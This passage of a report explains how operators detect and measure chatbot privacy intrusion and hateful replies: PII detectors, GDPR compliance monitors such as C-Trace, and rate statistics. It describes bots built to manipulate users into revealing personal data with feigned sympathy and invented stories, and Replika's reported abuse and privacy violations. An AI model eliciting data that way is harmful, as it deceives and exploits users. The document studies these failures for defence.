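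Even a low error rate can also produce many false alarms in ordinary traffic. Hsu and Berlin set their thresholds on 100,000 real chatbot conversations so that the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of them in each category. That allows up to 100 wrongly flagged conversations per category, or 1,200 across the 12 categories if none is flagged twice. They suggest using the detector as a first stage, with slower checks on whatever it flags.

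### What these detectors miss

Missing context may be the most common problem for chatbots. De Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on short English texts, some of which included a phrase such as "my home landline number" before or after the personal information. Recall was 86% with the phrase before the information, 71% with it after, and 58% without it. For phone numbers, recall fell from 92% with the phrase in front to 32% without it. People who answer a bot's question often type only the number, so an operator should give the detector the question as well as the answer.

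Unusual formats cause further misses. Privacy Filter found 67% of items with digits written as words and 63% of those with odd spacing. In the test by Vats and colleagues, Presidio found only 2% of partial mentions, such as the last four digits of an identity number. Detection rates also vary by language. For several kinds of identity and card number, Hsu and Berlin's detector found at least 97% in six European languages but only about 65% to 77% in Hindi and Telugu.

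Details that are harmless on their own can also reveal something private when combined. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a guest who asks an accommodation provider for a fridge that stays cold, meals with the grams of carbohydrate listed, and a juice box by the bed. Together, these requests suggest diabetes. Similarly, a job, a village and an unusual hobby might together identify one person.

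The benchmark has 5,000 synthetic messages with groups of two to four such clues. A detector gets full credit for a group if it finds every clue, names what they reveal, and reports only facts that the sender wants to hide. On a scale of 0 to 100, Presidio and Privacy Filter scored 0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.4, and a small model trained on the benchmark scored 79.8 on benchmark messages it had not been trained on. Four human reviewers scored 23.0 unaided and 53.7 with suggestions from Claude Opus 5, which scored 60.1 alone.

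These results probably overstate the language models' performance, since models from some of the same families helped write and check the messages. It is also unclear how often such clues occur in real conversations. When the researchers searched documents written by people, only 20 of the 104 groups they found passed their quality check. Still, the reviewers' low score suggests that human labels may omit most leaks of this kind, so operators that measure recall against those labels could get misleading results.

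### Questions that ask for personal data

Pattern matching that looks for dates, names or numbers misses the question "What is your date of birth?" because it contains none of them. Adding "date of birth" to a word list would catch the question, but would also flag "I don't need your date of birth". A useful check must determine whether the bot is requesting information, what information it is requesting, and whether the task requires it.

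Le, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Alexa, is the skill always safe?*, built such a check for skills, the apps that outside developers run on Amazon's voice assistant. It searches questions and commands, such as "Please tell me your phone number", for words for personal data. If the skill has declared a permission for that data, the check accepts the request. Otherwise it compares the request with the skill's description. If the description doesn't mention the data, the check uses a language model to decide whether the skill would need it anyway. A restaurant finder had reason to ask for a zip code because its description said it looked for places nearby, but a skill offering pest control tips had no such reason to ask for a phone number.

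Le and colleagues ran the check on sample conversations with 54,587 skills. It found 637 that asked for personal information and flagged 142 of them as suspicious, 141 correctly. The one wrongly flagged was a storytelling skill in which one character asked another for his address. Most of the 141 skills asked only for a name, while four asked for a home address. The precision of 99% may be somewhat too high, because the researchers had revised their rules after inspecting skills by hand. They found no missed cases, but for skills in which the check detected no requests for personal information, they inspected a sample of only 100.

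Results also depend on what counts as a violation. *SkillExplorer*, an earlier survey by Guo, Lin and colleagues of 30,801 voice apps on Amazon's and Google's platforms, found 1,141 that requested private information without following the developer rules. Le and colleagues were more lenient and accepted undeclared requests that suited the skill's function.

Today's chatbots phrase requests more freely than these apps did. *Detecting Asks in SE attacks* (2020), a study of fraudsters' messages, notes that requests for sensitive information are not always explicit. A bot could write "I can continue once I have your ID", which is neither a question nor a command. A language-model grader would probably recognise this as a request. It should read the whole reply, because bots designed to extract data often dealt with the user's request before asking for personal information in *Malicious LLM-Based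 Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), an experiment on disclosure.

To judge whether the request is relevant, the grader also needs a description of the bot's task. General models may need training for this. *CAPID* (2026) tested whether models could tell which personal details in a user's message were relevant to the user's question. Training raised one small model's accuracy from 51% to 93%. Judging whether a bot's question is relevant is a slightly different task, so these figures are only a rough guide.

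### Consent and purpose

Some violations depend on what happened earlier in a conversation. The same marketing email may be lawful if the customer has agreed to it and unlawful otherwise. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes C-Trace, a monitor built to handle such cases. It supervises an agent, here a chatbot that can use software tools to look up a customer or issue a refund.

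C-Trace records messages, tool calls, consents and deletion requests as a sequence of events. It labels them with the kinds of personal data they carry and the purposes they serve, then applies four rules based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law:

- The agent needs prior consent to process data, except for purposes that have another legal basis, such as customer support.
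- Every purpose must be one that the operator has declared.
- A tool call may carry only the kinds of data that its purpose requires.
- Once someone has asked for erasure, the agent may not disclose that person's data again.

C-Trace's monitor can let an event through, remove the unnecessary data from it, or block it. Consent counts only if the application has recorded it, for example through an opt-in button, so typing "I already consented yesterday" is not enough.

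The researchers tested four agents: a shop assistant, an airline's service bot, a medical records agent and a bank's onboarding agent. All used GPT-4o mini, a fairly old model, and the researchers set it to carry out requests without refusing. Each agent faced 100 conversations designed to break each rule, plus 100 legitimate ones. The table adds up the results for the four agents, so each figure is out of 400.

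| Monitor | Violations of consent | Undeclared purposes | Unnecessary data | Disclosures after erasure | Legitimate conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 318 | 239 | 306 | 170 | 0 |
| Regular expressions | 313 | 197 | 0 | 163 | 127 |
| Presidio | 311 | 220 | 70 | 163 | 6 |
| C-Trace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The regular-expression filter blocked any tool call with payment details, a date of birth, a government identity number or health data. It therefore stopped all the unnecessary data in the test, but it also flagged nearly every legitimate conversation at the bank, which has to check identities. Presidio raised few false alarms. Neither tool keeps a record of earlier events, so both missed nearly all the consent violations and most of those involving purpose or erasure.

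C-Trace's perfect result assumes exact extraction, meaning that the software correctly identifies the personal data in every event. Under that assumption, it catches every violation by construction, so the result confirms that the rules work as intended but doesn't predict performance in live use. When Kahani and colleagues randomly deleted 10% of the data labels, C-Trace missed up to 12% of violations, depending on the agent and the rule. When they deleted half the labels, it missed up to 60% for one agent. Adding wrong labels at a 10% rate produced false alarms in up to 16% of legitimate conversations.

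Real detectors could easily miss more than 10% of items, since Privacy Filter missed 14% even with a helpful phrase just before them. The researchers also left the purpose labels intact, so the test doesn't show what happens when the software misjudges why the agent is using the data. The law itself is sometimes unclear. A language model that judged violations from the text of the GDPR agreed with the study's verdict 99% of the time on unnecessary data, but only 71% of the time on consent.

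A more basic limitation of C-Trace is that its rule on unnecessary data covers tool calls but not the bot's questions. A bot could ask for a date of birth without breaking the rule, and C-Trace would step in only when the bot tried to pass the answer to a tool. An operator would need a separate check for intrusive questions, like the one for Alexa skills.

### Requests for data about someone else

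A user's request for information about another person may contain no personal data, as in "Where does my new neighbour work?" An operator can give the request to a grader that applies a written policy. The policy might allow requests for a minister's office address or a shop's phone number, but not for a private person's home address, medical history or daily movements.

Some detectors already make a similar distinction for data in text. An internal version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter labels public addresses, such as an official state residence, separately from private ones. *Disclose with Care* (2026), a study of interview chatbots, instructed a language model to flag information only if it concerned a real person "not in a public context", whether or not it identified that person uniquely.

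Sharing the same fact can be appropriate in one setting and intrusive in another, so a list of public and private facts is not enough to detect intrusion. In Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the norms of the setting the information came from depend on the person it is about, its sender, its recipient, its type and the terms on which it is shared. A patient expects a doctor to tell a pharmacist about her diabetes, but not to tell her employer.

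An address can be widely known and still deserve protection. A woman's neighbours and her postman know where she lives. If a stranger asks an assistant to find her address, her working hours and a photo of her front door, each item may be public somewhere, but no one who shared it expected this use. Gumusel and colleagues note that Nissenbaum similarly regards online profiling as a risk because it moves data from one context to another.

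*QuasiLeak-Bench* turns this idea into rules that a detector can apply. For each of 20 situations, each with a recipient and a purpose, experts decided which of eight facts about the sender to share, hide or treat as unimportant. For example, the sender may tell a clinic about their diabetes, but not an accommodation provider. Only 39% of the facts revealed in the messages were ones to hide, so a detector that flagged every revealed fact, whatever the situation, would raise more false alarms than correct ones.

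A public chatbot seldom has such clear information. It has only what users say about themselves, and a user who claims to be the neighbour's brother may be lying. The rest of the conversation could help, since several searches about the same private person are more worrying than one. According to *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026), some systems examine an agent's full record, including its tool calls, but they can be expensive or work only with particular software. There seem to be no published figures for how accurately graders judge requests about other people, so an operator would have to test its own grader.

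### One delivery conversation, four detectors

Suppose the delivery customer answers both of the bot's questions, learns that a neighbour has taken in the parcel, and asks for the neighbour's mobile number. The table shows how each type of detector should respond, based on its design.

| Step | Personal-data detector | Check on the bot's questions | C-Trace | Grader for requests about others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
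| Bot asks for the postcode | Finds nothing | Allows it | No rule applies | Not relevant |
| Customer gives it | May flag it | Not relevant | Allows its use to find the parcel | Not relevant |
| Bot asks for the identity number | Finds nothing | Flags it | No rule applies | Not relevant |
| Customer gives it | Probably flags it | Not relevant | Blocks it if the bot passes it to a tool | Not relevant |
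| Customer asks for the neighbour's number | Finds nothing | Not relevant | No rule applies | Flags it |

The personal-data detector's flags are the hardest to interpret. Presidio would probably not flag the postcode, while another tool might flag both the postcode and the identity number, even though only the identity number was given in answer to an intrusive question. An operator that counted these flags would mostly measure how often customers give personal details, not how often its bot asks intrusive questions.

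The check on questions is the only one that can act before the customer types the identity number, provided it runs before the bot's message appears. To give the right result, it needs an accurate description of the task. Some countries require the recipient's identity number to clear an imported parcel through customs, so the question would be legitimate there. The operator would have to list the number as necessary for customs clearance but not for domestic deliveries, and the check would need information on which kind of parcel the customer was asking about.

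## How chatbots lead people to reveal personal information

A customer might leave an optional identity-number box blank on a form but type the number when a helpful delivery bot asks for it. In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024) compared the two formats by having 41 people answer ten questions in a chat and ten in an online questionnaire. The topics were a pet, a graduation ceremony and a morning routine, and each person had a different one in each format. A refusal scored 0, an exact answer 1, and an answer with unnecessary detail up to 2. The questionnaires averaged 12 points and the chats 15, and the chat answers were more than 50% longer.

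The chatbot was crude and sometimes changed the subject abruptly to keep to its script, so eloquence probably doesn't explain the difference. Most of the extra detail was harmless, since the average number of identifying details rose only from 0.9 to 1.3 per person. The participants came from computer science circles and knew the study was about privacy, which may have made them more guarded than the public. On the other hand, the researchers had promised to anonymise the participants' answers and keep them from outside AI companies.

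### What a conversation adds

One explanation is reciprocity, the tendency to share personal information with someone who has shared theirs. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews experiments in which people told a computer more about themselves after it had "disclosed" something first. The benefits depended on whether the computer's disclosure seemed relevant and appropriate. Because a chatbot has no private life, only the user gives up privacy in such an exchange.

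Apparent empathy can also lead people to reveal more. If someone mentions that their mother has died, a chatbot can express sympathy and ask how they are coping, which a form cannot do. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) cites a psychological model in which people who feel understood say more, which gives the listener more to respond to. People may also expect less judgement from a machine. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) mentions research that found people disclosed as much about themselves to chatbots as to other people.

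A chatbot asks its questions one at a time, so people can't see in advance how much they will be asked, as they usually can with a form. Someone who gives a first name, then a town, then an employer may become identifiable without answering any question that seemed intrusive. This gradual escalation resembles how friendships develop, from small talk to more intimate subjects.

Finally, people may answer a question because it seems necessary for the help they want. Someone who asks for career advice expects questions about skills and experience, and can't easily tell which other details the bot needs. In the experiment described next, however, a participant who wanted to change jobs was willing to tell the bot about problems with colleagues but objected when it asked for a name and age.

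### An experiment with bots built to collect personal data

The most direct evidence comes from *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, a randomised experiment that Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) presented at the USENIX Security conference. They assigned 502 people to twelve bots, which combined four conversational styles with three openly available language models. Participants could chat about anything. They learned only afterwards that the researchers had built some of the bots to elicit personal data, and they could then withdraw.

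The ordinary bot had no instructions to collect data. The direct bot asked for it openly, and the "user-benefit" bot was meant to help with the person's request before asking. The reciprocal bot also helped first, but it added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality. A language model counted the items of personal data in each conversation, and its results agreed well with a researcher's coding of a sample (kappa = 0.82).

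| Style | Personal data disclosed | Conversations in which people showed discomfort | Confirmed cases of false details (40 in total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost none | Not reported | 3 |
| Direct | Most, about level with user-benefit | 34% | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most, about level with direct | 19% | 17 |
| Reciprocal | More than ordinary, less than the other two | None | 4 |

The paper charts how much personal information people disclosed but gives no averages. A King's College London press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), puts the increase at "up to 12.5 times". This figure is hard to interpret because people told the ordinary bot almost nothing, so even a modest amount of disclosure would be a large multiple.

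Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal style the most effective because people gave it mostly truthful information and suspected little, although it collected less than the direct and user-benefit styles. People trusted the reciprocal bot as much as they trusted the ordinary bot, and found its questions about as relevant and justified. The three data-collecting bots asked for personal data about equally often, so much of the difference between them probably came from how they asked. One user of the direct bot wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." A few people objected to the reciprocal bot because its stories seemed inauthentic or because they saw no reason for an AI to want the information.

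The harm from each style therefore depends on what the operator wants. A fraudster who needs a real name would do better with the reciprocal bot, while one who wants as many details as possible might prefer the direct bot and accept that some are false. Much of what people disclosed was fairly mild, with age, hobbies and country coming up most often, and health and income less often.

The largest of the three models collected the most data, partly because it tended to ask several questions in a row. People noticed that it asked for too much but did not rate it as a greater privacy risk than the smaller models.

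Zhan and colleagues also gave 50 other people a form where they could enter personal details in return for a more personalised chat. Only 12 (24%) entered anything, and four of those gave false details. By contrast, 79 of the 83 people (95%) who used the largest model in its user-benefit or reciprocal style disclosed something.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of conversation. People using the form could click a button to continue without giving any data, whereas even a passing mention of a hobby counted as disclosure in a chat. The researchers had also chosen the two bots that collected the most personal data for the comparison, and had recruited the form group separately. The smaller difference that Ive and colleagues found is a better guide to how much extra detail people give once they have agreed to answer, but it does not show how many would have refused altogether.

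The experiment shows what a dishonest operator could achieve, but not how often public chatbots behave this way. Each person had only one conversation, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, building such a chatbot takes only modest skill, and Zhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT Store, where outside developers publish custom versions of ChatGPT, had more than three million bots. A platform that large can't rely on inspecting each bot by hand.

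### What people reveal in ordinary chats

Researchers outside the chatbot companies rarely have access to private chats, so they mostly study conversations that users have published or shared. Mireshghallah and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of one million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The users got free access to the models and agreed to let researchers publish their chats.

The team ran a commercial detector from Microsoft on 5,000 English conversations, each from a different internet address. The detector found personal information in more than 70% of users' queries, even though WildChat's curators had already tried to remove such data. Personal information also appeared in tasks that don't seem personal, such as translation (48% of requests) and code editing (16%). Almost 15% of queries touched on sensitive matters outside the detector's categories, such as sexual preferences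 or drug use.

The 70% figure overstates the share of people who revealed something about themselves, because the detector flagged names of people and organisations, and many WildChat users asked for stories with invented characters. WildChat also required no account, so it may have attracted people who didn't want embarrassing or forbidden requests linked to their own accounts elsewhere. The study is best read as a record of how people used an anonymous service in the early years of ChatGPT.

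Mollaeefar and colleagues used a newer and much larger sample. In August 2025, they collected conversations from ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot that users had shared through public links and that search engines or web archives had recorded. They analysed 100,342 of them, 87% from ChatGPT. They kept only the users' messages. Software first substituted placeholders for data with a fixed format, such as email addresses. A language model running on the researchers' own computer then looked for less obvious disclosures and rated their risk.

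They found private data in 8,131 conversations, or 8%. This is far below the 70% in WildChat, probably in large part because Mollaeefar and colleagues tried to exclude public figures and other public information. The 9,623 disclosures included:

| Type of data | Disclosures |
|---|---|
| Locations | 3,485 |
| Names, jobs, family and other profile details | 2,217 |
| Account and government identifiers | 1,030 |
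| Contact details | 829 |
| Financial data | 447 |
| Health data | 327 |
| Passwords, access keys and similar | 250 |

Names and other profile details may actually be more common than locations, because in a check of 200 conversations, the software reported about twice as many locations as human experts did and far fewer profile details. The researchers rated 76% of the disclosures as low risk and 23% as high or critical. A password or a child's data could count as critical only if the user had revealed the information itself, not just mentioned the subject.

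### Disclosure late in long conversations

Long conversations contained private data more often. Of the 2,036 that were too long for the software to process in one piece (more than about 15,000 characters), 407 (20%) contained a disclosure, two and a half times the overall rate. Some increase is expected, because a longer conversation gives people more opportunities to reveal something.

Mollaeefar and colleagues then divided each of these 407 conversations into quarters by the number of user messages. The final quarter contained 60% of the 1,182 disclosures, while the first three contained 13%, 12% and 15%. They suggest that users may become less aware of privacy as a conversation goes on.

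The pattern doesn't fit gradual escalation very well. Disclosures were nearly flat until the end, whereas steadily growing trust should have raised them each quarter. High-risk disclosures were also less concentrated in the final quarter (54%) than low-risk ones (65%), although growing intimacy should affect the most private matters most.

The researchers acknowledge that the structure of the task could produce the same result. For example, a user might spend an hour improving a cover letter and add a name, address and phone number only when it is ready to send. The researchers also counted disclosures rather than conversations, so a few users who pasted in long documents near the end could have a large effect. The 407 conversations are only 5% of those with private data, so the 60% figure should not be applied to ordinary short chats.

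### What shared links can show

Shared links are good evidence that people put passwords, health details and addresses into chats that strangers could later read, but much weaker evidence of how common this is in private use. Mollaeefar and colleagues regard 8% as a lower bound, because people presumably share the chats they consider suitable for others to see. This is plausible, especially as the researchers left out uploaded files and did not treat religion, political opinion or sexual orientation as separate categories. But the figure could still be too high for private use, because people may be especially likely to share chats about a CV or a trip, which would contain more names and places than a typical chat.

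The sample also cannot show how often the chatbots were at fault, because the researchers removed all the replies. A user who gave an address may have volunteered it or given it because the bot asked. The 8% is the share of conversations in which users disclosed personal information, so an operator can't use it as a rate of privacy intrusion per assistant turn.

### Harms reported by Replika users

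Companion bots have more opportunity to draw out private details because they talk to the same person for months and often ask about that person's life. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the CHI 2025 conference, examines 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users of Replika, a companion app with more than 10 million users. The excerpts come from posts and screenshots shared on Replika's largest Reddit forum between March 2017 and March 2023.

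Two researchers developed categories of harm and labelled 2,000 excerpts, and GPT-4o labelled the rest. On the first 2,000, GPT-4o's labels agreed moderately well with the researchers' (kappa = 0.66). The six main categories together contain 10,314 instances of harmful behaviour. The largest, harassment and violence, has 3,539, nearly half of them unwanted sexual remarks or other sexual misconduct.

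Verbal abuse and hate account for 972 instances (9.4%). Of these, 658 are verbal abuse, such as telling a user "You're a failure", and 314 are biased opinions about groups, the category closest to this report's definition of hate speech. Privacy violations account for 424 instances (4.1%).

The privacy count needs particular care because it includes cases where the bot only implied that it had violated someone's privacy. For example, Replika said that it had probably sneaked into a house and used a hidden camera, which a chatbot cannot do. Other users reported that it seemed to know their nicknames or what they were wearing, though they had never told it. Some of these cases may have been real leaks and others lucky guesses, but readers cannot tell which from a screenshot. Zhang and colleagues observe that companion bots ask probing questions, but they do not count these questions separately.

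The excerpts are also a self-selected sample. Users post what they find funny, touching or shocking, so neither 972 nor 424 can be used to estimate a rate for ordinary conversations. The selection probably affects the two categories differently, because users are more likely to post an insult than a friendly question about somebody's divorce. The ratio of roughly two to one between abuse and privacy violations may therefore reflect what people notice as much as what Replika did. The data also end in March 2023, before most of today's companion bots existed.

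### Whether willing disclosure is a problem

A reasonable objection is that most of these people chose to share their information and got something in return. A chatbot can't give useful advice about an illness or a marriage without some facts, and Mireshghallah and colleagues note that designers may encourage disclosure to support people's mental health. Some participants in Zhan's experiment enjoyed the reciprocal bot, and one planned to follow its suggestions.

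The objection is weaker when people misunderstand who can read what they write. In 2025, many ChatGPT users were shocked that their shared chats appeared in Google's search results. They had created the links themselves, but Mollaeefar and colleagues take the backlash as a sign that many had not understood the consequences. The companies worked to remove the links from search results, but copies could remain in web archives.

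When Ive and colleagues asked their 41 participants about the risks of chatbots, only 11 mentioned that chatbots store and use people's data, and most were unclear about how. Twelve of the 41 took no steps to protect their privacy when using chatbots, even though the group was technically educated. Mollaeefar and colleagues also cite interviews with 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support. These users knew that what they shared was sensitive but underestimated the long-term consequences of sharing it.

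A user's consent also does not cover information about other people. One participant in Zhan's experiment discussed relationships with siblings and gave the bot their names, addresses and occupations. The siblings had no say in this, and the participant became uneasy only when the bot asked for contact details.

The experiment gives another reason not to treat users' willingness to disclose information as proof that the disclosure was harmless. Participants were randomly assigned to one of two bots that collected data for the same purpose, but they were much more likely to protect themselves with false details when the bot was blunt than when it was sympathetic. An operator that waits for complaints would therefore be most likely to hear about the blunt bot and miss the sympathetic one, so it needs to check what its bots ask for even when users seem happy to answer.

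## How flagged messages become a rate

Suppose an operator finds 40 hateful replies in a week's logs. To work out how often its bot fails, it has to decide what to divide the 40 by, allow for the detector's mistakes, and estimate how much the result could vary by chance.

### Four rates from one log

Suppose a general assistant gave 100,000 replies in one week, in 20,000 conversations with 8,000 users. Its input check flagged 500 of the users' messages as offensive. Reviewers read the whole log and found 40 hateful replies in 16 conversations with 10 users. Thirty of the 40 replies answered flagged messages.

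| Denominator | Calculation | Rate | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant turns | 40 / 100,000 | 0.04% | 40 |
| Conversations | 16 / 20,000 | 0.08% | 80 |
| Users | 10 / 8,000 | 0.125% | 125 |
| Flagged prompts | 30 / 500 | 6% | 6,000 |

All four rates are correct, though the largest is 150 times the smallest. The rate per turn best describes the bot's replies in general. The rate per user is the chance that a customer received at least one hateful reply that week. The rate per flagged prompt measures how the bot responds to provocation, and it excludes the ten hateful replies to messages that the input check did not flag.

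The two rates can also change by different amounts. Suppose one user provoked 20 of the 40 flagged replies, all in a single conversation, and does not return the following week. If nothing else changes, the rate per 100,000 turns halves to 20, but the rate per 100,000 users falls only from 125 to 113. An operator that tracked only the rate per turn might mistakenly attribute the drop to its latest update.

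Failures probably cluster in this way. The Microsoft study *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for eight worrying behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions, in 705 conversations from a dataset on delusions and chatbots. Seven were common enough to measure. Once one of these had appeared, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the bot's next reply. The study did not include hate speech among the eight behaviours.

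The share of conversations flagged also depends on their length. If 40 in every 100,000 replies are hateful and failures are independent, a customer-service chat with five replies has a 0.2% chance of containing a hateful one, while a companion chat with 200 replies has a chance of about 8%. The companion bot would look far worse per conversation even though its individual replies were just as safe.

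Pinterest calculates its rate by dividing views of violating posts by all views, because one post may reach nobody and another may reach millions (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Most chatbot replies have a single reader, so counting turns gives nearly the same rate as counting views. The exception is a bot that posts in public, as Tay did.

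Privacy intrusion further complicates the choice of denominator. If an assistant gives out a stranger's address, a rate per user leaves out the person harmed, who is usually not a user. To measure how often a bot asks for personal data it doesn't need, an operator could divide the number of unnecessary requests by the number of times the bot asked for any personal data, since a reply that doesn't ask for any can't fail in this way.

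### Why most flags can be wrong

Reviewers can rarely read a whole log, so operators depend on detectors. Suppose 39 of every 100,000 assistant turns are hateful, about the rate OpenAI measured for one of its models in 2026. Suppose also that the detector catches 95% of the hateful turns and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Hateful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 37 | 1,000 | 1,037 |
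| Not flagged | 2 | 98,961 | 98,963 |
| Total | 39 | 99,961 | 100,000 |

Under 4% of the flagged turns are hateful, even though both of the detector's error rates seem low. Harmless turns outnumber hateful ones by more than 2,500 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more false flags than correct ones. An operator that published its flag count as a hate rate would report about 27 times the true figure.

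Better recall would hardly help, since raising it to 100% would add only two correct flags. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 900 wrong flags and lift precision to 27%. Dobi and colleagues reached the same conclusion at Pinterest, where they write their grader's instructions to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable.

Having a language model confirm a fast classifier's flags also improves precision. When Akpinar and colleagues tried this on 177 replies from the delusion dataset, a human reviewer upheld 97% of the confirmed flags, compared with 66% of those from the classifier alone. Precision would be lower in ordinary traffic, where the behaviours are much rarer, but the classifier would reduce the language model's workload more. On a sample of WildChat, it cut that workload by 97%.

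### Correcting for the detector's errors

Specificity is the share of harmless turns that a detector correctly leaves unflagged, so a false-positive rate of 1% means a specificity of 99%. An operator that knows the specificity and the recall can work back from the flagged rate to the true one:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders. The numerator is the flagged rate minus the false-positive rate, and the denominator is recall minus the false-positive rate. In the example, that gives (0.01037 − 0.01) / 0.94, or about 39 per 100,000.

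The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either one causes a large error in the difference. Suppose the false-positive rate is 1.04% but the operator assumes it is 1%. The detector flags about 1,077 turns, and the estimate is 82 per 100,000, roughly double the true rate. If the false-positive rate is actually 0.96%, the estimate falls below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review that uses the same correction, replaces negative estimates with zero.

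An operator would need labels for roughly 240,000 harmless turns to estimate a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.04 percentage points with 95% confidence. If it had that many labels from its own traffic, it could estimate the rate of harmful turns from them and would hardly need the detector.

Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate, that accounts for uncertainty about both the detector and the traffic. Suppose the operator has tested its detector on 10,000 harmless turns and 1,000 hateful ones. With the 1,037 flags in the example, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 250 per 100,000. Checking more traffic would barely narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the test on harmless turns. If the operator labels more turns, nearly all of them should therefore be harmless ones.

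According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the formula's denominator is small. Weak detectors have this problem. With 30% recall and the same specificity, the denominator is 0.29, and dividing by it more than triples any error in the numerator.

The correction also assumes that error rates are the same in live traffic as in the test, which may not be true. For example, a week of news about a racist attack could add many replies to the log that condemn racism, which many detectors wrongly flag. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure their grader's errors on a random subset of the daily sample they use to calculate the rate.

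A more reliable method is to have people read the flagged turns. In the example, they would uphold 37 of the 1,037 flags, and dividing by the recall of 95% gives 39. This calculation doesn't use the false-positive rate. A mistake about recall still matters, but less. If recall were only 50%, the true rate would be 74, not 39. Reading the flagged turns doesn't measure recall, because the missed cases are among the turns nobody reads. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks measured precision but not recall or prevalence.

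Recall must also be measured on the same unit as the rate. A detector that catches something in 95% of bad conversations may catch far fewer than 95% of bad replies. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, encountered this problem with an ordering bot for a Singapore coffee brand. They measured recall separately for recurring patterns, single defects and whole conversations, and declined to combine the results into one number.

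No formula can repair another case in their study, in which an automated gate flagged none of 100 test conversations although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The gate failed a conversation only if the software hung or broke a fixed rule, and nobody had connected it to the language model that judged quality. In a set of 220 conversations, that model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but none of the notes reached the gate. An operator could catch such a fault by sending a few known violations through the whole system and checking that they appear in the final count.

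For everyday use, Dobi and colleagues report the uncorrected rate and apply the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, the false-positive rate is 96% of the measured rate. OpenAI's published rates are also uncorrected. If its grader flags 39 turns per 100,000, its false-positive rate can't be above 0.039%, far below the invented detector's 1%. But at a false-positive rate of 0.02%, about half of those 39 flags would be false alarms.

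### What a small count or a zero can show

Even a perfect detector leaves chance to deal with. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for a true count with no labelling errors.

| Turns checked | Hateful replies found | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 40 | 11 to 102 |
| 100,000 | 39 | 39 | 28 to 53 |
| 1,000,000 | 390 | 39 | 35 to 43 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many turns. These intervals treat every turn as independent. If the 39 hateful replies came from only eight conversations, the real uncertainty would be larger, because a similar week might have had five or twelve such conversations. An operator can account for this by resampling whole conversations instead of single turns when calculating the interval, or by checking only one turn from each conversation.

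A chatbot that produces no hateful replies in a sample may still produce them at a low rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent turns is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. When no failures are seen, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. If 100,000 turns contain no hateful replies, the true rate could still be near 3 per 100,000. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) notes equivalently that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

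The rule gives only a loose limit for a small bot. A shop that finds no hate in the 5,000 replies its assistant sends in a month can rule out only rates above 60 per 100,000, so its bot could be worse than the one in the example. The rule also accounts only for chance, not for what the detector misses. Zero flags in 100 conversations puts an upper limit of about 3% on how often the coffee bot's gate would flag a conversation, but people found 23 defects in those same conversations.

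Detecting a new type of failure takes more data than finding a single example. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers assumed that their audit would detect any new type of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled turns, and allowed for up to ten new types at once. Under those assumptions, the audit could reliably detect rates down to 2.86 per 100,000. The rule of three gives about the same limit for a sample one-seventh the size because it requires only one case, while the audit required ten.

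### Sampling for rare failures

Human labels are expensive, and a random sample wastes most of them. Among 3,000 random turns, reviewers would expect to find about one hateful reply. Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, or strata, usually by classifier score, and samples a larger share of the suspicious groups. The operator then scales each group's result up to the group's full size. The following example uses an invented set of 100,000 turns.

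| Classifier score | Turns | Turns read | Hateful replies found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 500 | 18 | 36 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 1,500 | 1 | 6 |
| Low | 90,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100,000 | 3,000 | 19 | 42 |

The 3,000 labels yield 19 hateful replies. The scaling is essential, because dividing 19 by 3,000 would give a rate of 633 per 100,000, which is far too high. The estimate is weakest for the bottom group because, by the rule of three, finding no hateful replies in 1,000 turns still allows up to 270 among the 90,000. Stratified sampling needs few labels to measure failures that the classifier gives at least a moderate score, but it helps little with coded hate that scores near zero.

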